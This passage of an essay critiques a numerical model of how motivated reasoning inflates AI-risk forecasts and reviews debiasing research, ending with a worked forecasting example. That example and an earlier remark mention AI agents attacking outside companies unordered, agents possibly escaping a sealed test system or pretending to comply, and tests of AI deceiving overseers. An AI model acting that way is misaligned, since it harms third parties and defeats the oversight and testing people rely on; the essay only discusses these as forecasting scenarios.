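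Even a bias this large would not explain the whole dispute over extinction. The odds given by two typical thinkers with opposite biases would differ by a factor of 6.6 × 6.6, or about 44. After two months of examining each other's reasons, the sceptical and concerned forecasters still differed by a factor of about 200.

### Which numbers come from studies

Only three of the typical thinker's eight factors are based on research. The largest of these, 1.9 for selecting evidence, comes from *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009). The paper pooled studies in which people reported or formed an opinion and then chose what to read about it, usually from a list of titles split evenly between the two sides. Their average preference for material that agreed with them was equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.92.

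The effect varies a lot around that average. On issues tied to people's values, the same conversion gives an odds ratio of about 4.3, though from only six sets of results. When opposing material was more useful for what people had to do next, they were about twice as likely to choose it as agreeing material. Someone who expects a debate, for instance, wants to know what the other side will say. People who felt unsure of their opinion also avoided opposing material more than confident people did. So a single factor of 1.9 for everyone who thinks about AI is hard to defend.

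Herd's figure for evaluation comes from a pooled analysis of political bias, apparently the one by Ditto and colleagues. He calculates that its average effect means people rate welcome evidence roughly 8% to 16% higher, and he uses the midpoint, 12%. For memory he uses 10%, the largest effect in the studies he looked at, some of which found no effect or even a reversed one. Hart and colleagues note that flawed methods in earlier studies exaggerated the average memory bias.

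The other numbers, including the 0.7, are guesses, and together they multiply the distortion almost fourfold. Herd calls the framing factors a "pure wild guess". He set the social factors by reasoning that trusted people supply a second set of motives and priors, which should roughly double the effect at each stage. Multiplying only the three factors that have studies behind them gives 1.9 × 1.12 × 1.1 = 2.3, which would turn 50% into 70%.

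### Testing the model

How much a biased quality rating distorts a reader's Bayes factor depends on how accurate sound studies are. Suppose a reader rates a study's quality as the chance that it is sound. A sound study reports danger 75% of the time if the danger is real and 25% of the time if it isn't, while an unsound one reports danger half the time in either case. A reader who gives the study a 60% chance of being sound should use a Bayes factor of 1.86. A reader whose rating is 12% higher, at 67%, will use 2.01, which is a distortion by a factor of 1.08. If sound studies were right 99% of the time, the same 12% would distort the Bayes factor by a factor of 1.26.

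The 12% also depends on how researchers number their scales. An average rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 14% higher than a rating of 3.5. If the researchers had numbered the same seven answers from 0 to 6, the ratings would be 3 and 2.5, and the first would be 20% higher.

The figure for selection has similar problems. People who pick 58% of the agreeing titles and 42% of the opposing ones have an odds ratio of 1.9, but they read only 1.4 times as many agreeing articles as opposing ones. Reading twice as many articles on one side also doesn't simply double a reader's odds, because the effect depends on how many articles they read. Suppose each article is independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5 in its own direction. Reading four agreeing articles and two opposing ones then makes the odds 1.5², or 2.25, times too high, while reading 20 and ten makes them 1.5¹⁰, or about 58,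 times too high. Readers who know that their list is lopsided can also allow for that.

Some of the eight stages probably overlap. If someone reads what a friend recommends, Herd counts the same reading list twice, with a factor of 1.9 for choosing it and another of 2 for the friend's influence. Without the second factor, the typical total falls from 9.0 to 4.5, and the adjusted total from 6.6 to 3.5. With the adjusted total, the person who should be at 50% then ends up at 78% instead of 87%.

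Biases can also cancel, as when a researcher's salary makes safety an attractive conclusion but their friends all expect disaster. The typical thinker's four personal factors multiply to 2.9 and the four social ones to 3.1, so if the two groups push in opposite directions, almost no bias is left. Herd's adjustment is a poor way to allow for this. If 0.7 means that 85% of the push goes one way and 15% goes the other, the total should be raised to the power of 0.7, because the factors multiply, which gives 4.7, or 82%.

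Herd's model also omits the effect of treating other people's opinions as evidence, which he thinks could matter more for non-experts than everything else in the table. The claim he stands by is that biases compound in complicated reasoning. This is plausible, but the 87% only illustrates how quickly they might compound.

Dividing an opinion's odds by 6.6 is not a sound way to correct it. Readers of the post objected that it came close to telling everyone to be less confident, when some people need to be more confident. One reported being underconfident on a short quiz, and another had learned from a few months of public forecasting to be slightly more confident. Herd replied that he thought there were few such people. "Less confident" is also ambiguous, because someone who gives extinction a 1% chance is 99% confident of survival, and moving towards 50% would make them far more alarmed.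 *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often don't know the direction or size of a bias, so they can't correct a forecast afterwards. They have to reduce the bias while they are forming the opinion.

### Whether training helps

Heerma van Voss and colleagues tested whether training reduces confirmation bias in more than half of one European country's national risk analysts, who estimate the chances of disasters such as floods and pandemics, and in 118 master's students. The training took about 40 minutes and combined an explanation of biases with a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, but the study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering similar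 questions a second time. Even after training, the analysts' answers showed the bias on at least 35% of the questions and the students' on at least 45%.

Both groups also thought they were less biased than the average person, and their estimates of their own bias were unrelated to the bias in their answers. So a forecaster who says "I've checked myself for bias" gives others little reason to believe it.

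Evidence from other training is mostly encouraging. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave 290 graduate students one training session, either before or after a business case that the students had not been told was a test. Those who had the training first made better decisions. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, Bishop (2026) reports that a semester-long course produced large improvements on several biases, some of which lasted up to 16 months.

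The average effect is smaller. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The pooled improvement was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would put the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of flaws that could skew its result, and whether the lessons carry over to real decisions is uncertain. None of this research tested people whose careers or friendships depend on what they conclude about AI.

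### Six remedies

Considering the opposite means asking why a conclusion might be wrong, or how one would have judged the same evidence if it had pointed the other way. It is probably the most familiar remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Psychologists tested it in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal accepts before anyone collects the data. People who considered the opposite showed little sign of choosing more balanced reading than a control group, or of judging what they read more evenly. Teaching people about bias did no better. A message about social norms did make their choice of reading less one-sided, which suggests that a community's expectations may matter more than individual resolve.

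There is better evidence for judging a study's methods before seeing its results. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) gives more detail on the four experiments that Celniker later published with Ditto. Participants rated research on the death penalty, on trigger warnings, or on whether liberals or conservatives are more biased. Hiding the results made people less inclined to mark down studies that went against their politics, but it clearly affected how far they changed their beliefs in only one of the four experiments. This is another reason to doubt that a 12% difference in ratings distorts the final odds by 12%.

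Celniker also cites research in which people agreed they should hide potentially biasing information from themselves but seldom did so when they had the chance. The practice may therefore work best when an institution requires it. For example, before a test of whether an AI system deceives its overseers, a funder could ask optimists and pessimists to approve the design and say what each result would mean.

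Herd also suggests stating probabilities as ranges, such as 10% to 30% instead of 20%. He offers no evidence that this reduces bias, and a range can be biased as easily as a single number. Ranges are mainly useful for showing other people how much weight to put on an estimate. The speaker should still explain the range, because "two to four years" could come from a careful model of something unpredictable or from a wild guess about something that others know well.

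Another suggestion is for people to give two estimates, one based only on their own reading and one that also considers what others think. Suppose Eva finds evidence that moves her from 50% to 75%. Finn finds nothing, but trusts Eva and says 75% too. Gita hears both, takes them for independent findings and multiplies the odds by three twice, which brings her to 90%. If Finn had said "50% on my own evidence, 75% counting Eva's", Gita would have stopped at 75%. Herd cites an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2011) in which a group's guesses became a less reliable guide when people could see one another's. This supports his account of the problem, but nobody seems to have directly tested whether giving two estimates solves it.

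Structured work with opponents has a mixed record. Kahneman and Klein agreed on when to trust intuition, but the forecasters' project on AI risk barely narrowed the gap between its two groups. Some people recommend that opponents argue each other's case. One of Herd's readers recalls a religious friend who became agnostic after a week of doing this, though that is a single anecdote. Anyone who tries it should probably read the evidence before taking a side, since participants in Little and Nunnari's experiment who knew their side from the start ended up with more slanted views.

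The last remedy is to make forecasts that resolve soon, so that mistakes become visible, though the evidence for it is indirect. In the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), Michael Noetel, one of Swaryandini's co-authors, says that hands-on practice with feedback reduces bias more than lessons that only explain it. According to the more cautious published review, researchers still need to find out which teaching methods work best. Feedback on short-term forecasts can show people that events they call 80% likely happen only 60% of the time, but not whether they are equally overconfident about extinction, for which there will be no such record.

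### A worked case

Suppose a reader called Dora wants to check her opinion of the claim that, by the end of 2028, AI agents will do at least $1 billion of damage in a single attack that nobody ordered. Her numbers in this example are invented.

1. She writes down her first answer, 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. She also writes down her stake: she gives money to an AI safety group, and several of her friends work in the field.

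2. She considers the opposite. Developers have had a reason to restrict their agents since OpenAI's attacked outside companies in the summer of 2026, and $1 billion is a very large loss for one attack. She had already thought of both points, so she stays at 80%.

3. She separates her own view from her friends'. Three of them expect such an attack, and she had let each one double her odds, which multiplied them by eight. Without her friends she would be at 1 to 2, or 33%. She asks how they reached their view and learns that two of them took it from the third. She now counts them as one source, doubles her odds once and arrives at 50%.

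4. She judges a method before seeing the result. A colleague shows her the design of a new test of whether AI agents stay inside a sealed-off computer system. She decides that the agents have a 60% chance of breaking out in the test if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Then she learns that they stayed inside. The Bayes factor is 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or 0.57, which takes her to 36%. Without her written figures, she might have decided that the agents were only pretending.

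5. She goes through the claim with a sceptic. They notice that she had been leaving out attacks like the one in 2026, in which the agents were pursuing a goal that people had set, though nobody had told them to attack. The wording covers such cases, so she goes back up to 50%. She notes that this corrects a misreading and is not new evidence about AI.

6. She records a range of 30% to 70% around her 50%, and adds a forecast that she can check in six months. She gives a 40% chance that a developer will confirm another unordered attack on an outside company. If that happens she will move to 65%, and if it doesn't she will move to 40%. Weighted by their chances, these two figures average 50%, as they should. If they averaged 45%, she would already expect to become less worried and ought to lower her estimate now.

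Dora's largest change came from asking where her friends had got their opinion. People can count one source three times without any motive, and the mistake can raise or lower an estimate. A sceptic might start at 20% because three friends had each halved the odds. If the sceptic then found that all three were repeating one person, the same correction would raise the estimate to 50%. But motive may explain why Dora had not asked before. If her friends had told her that such an attack was unlikely, she might have asked for their reasons straight away.
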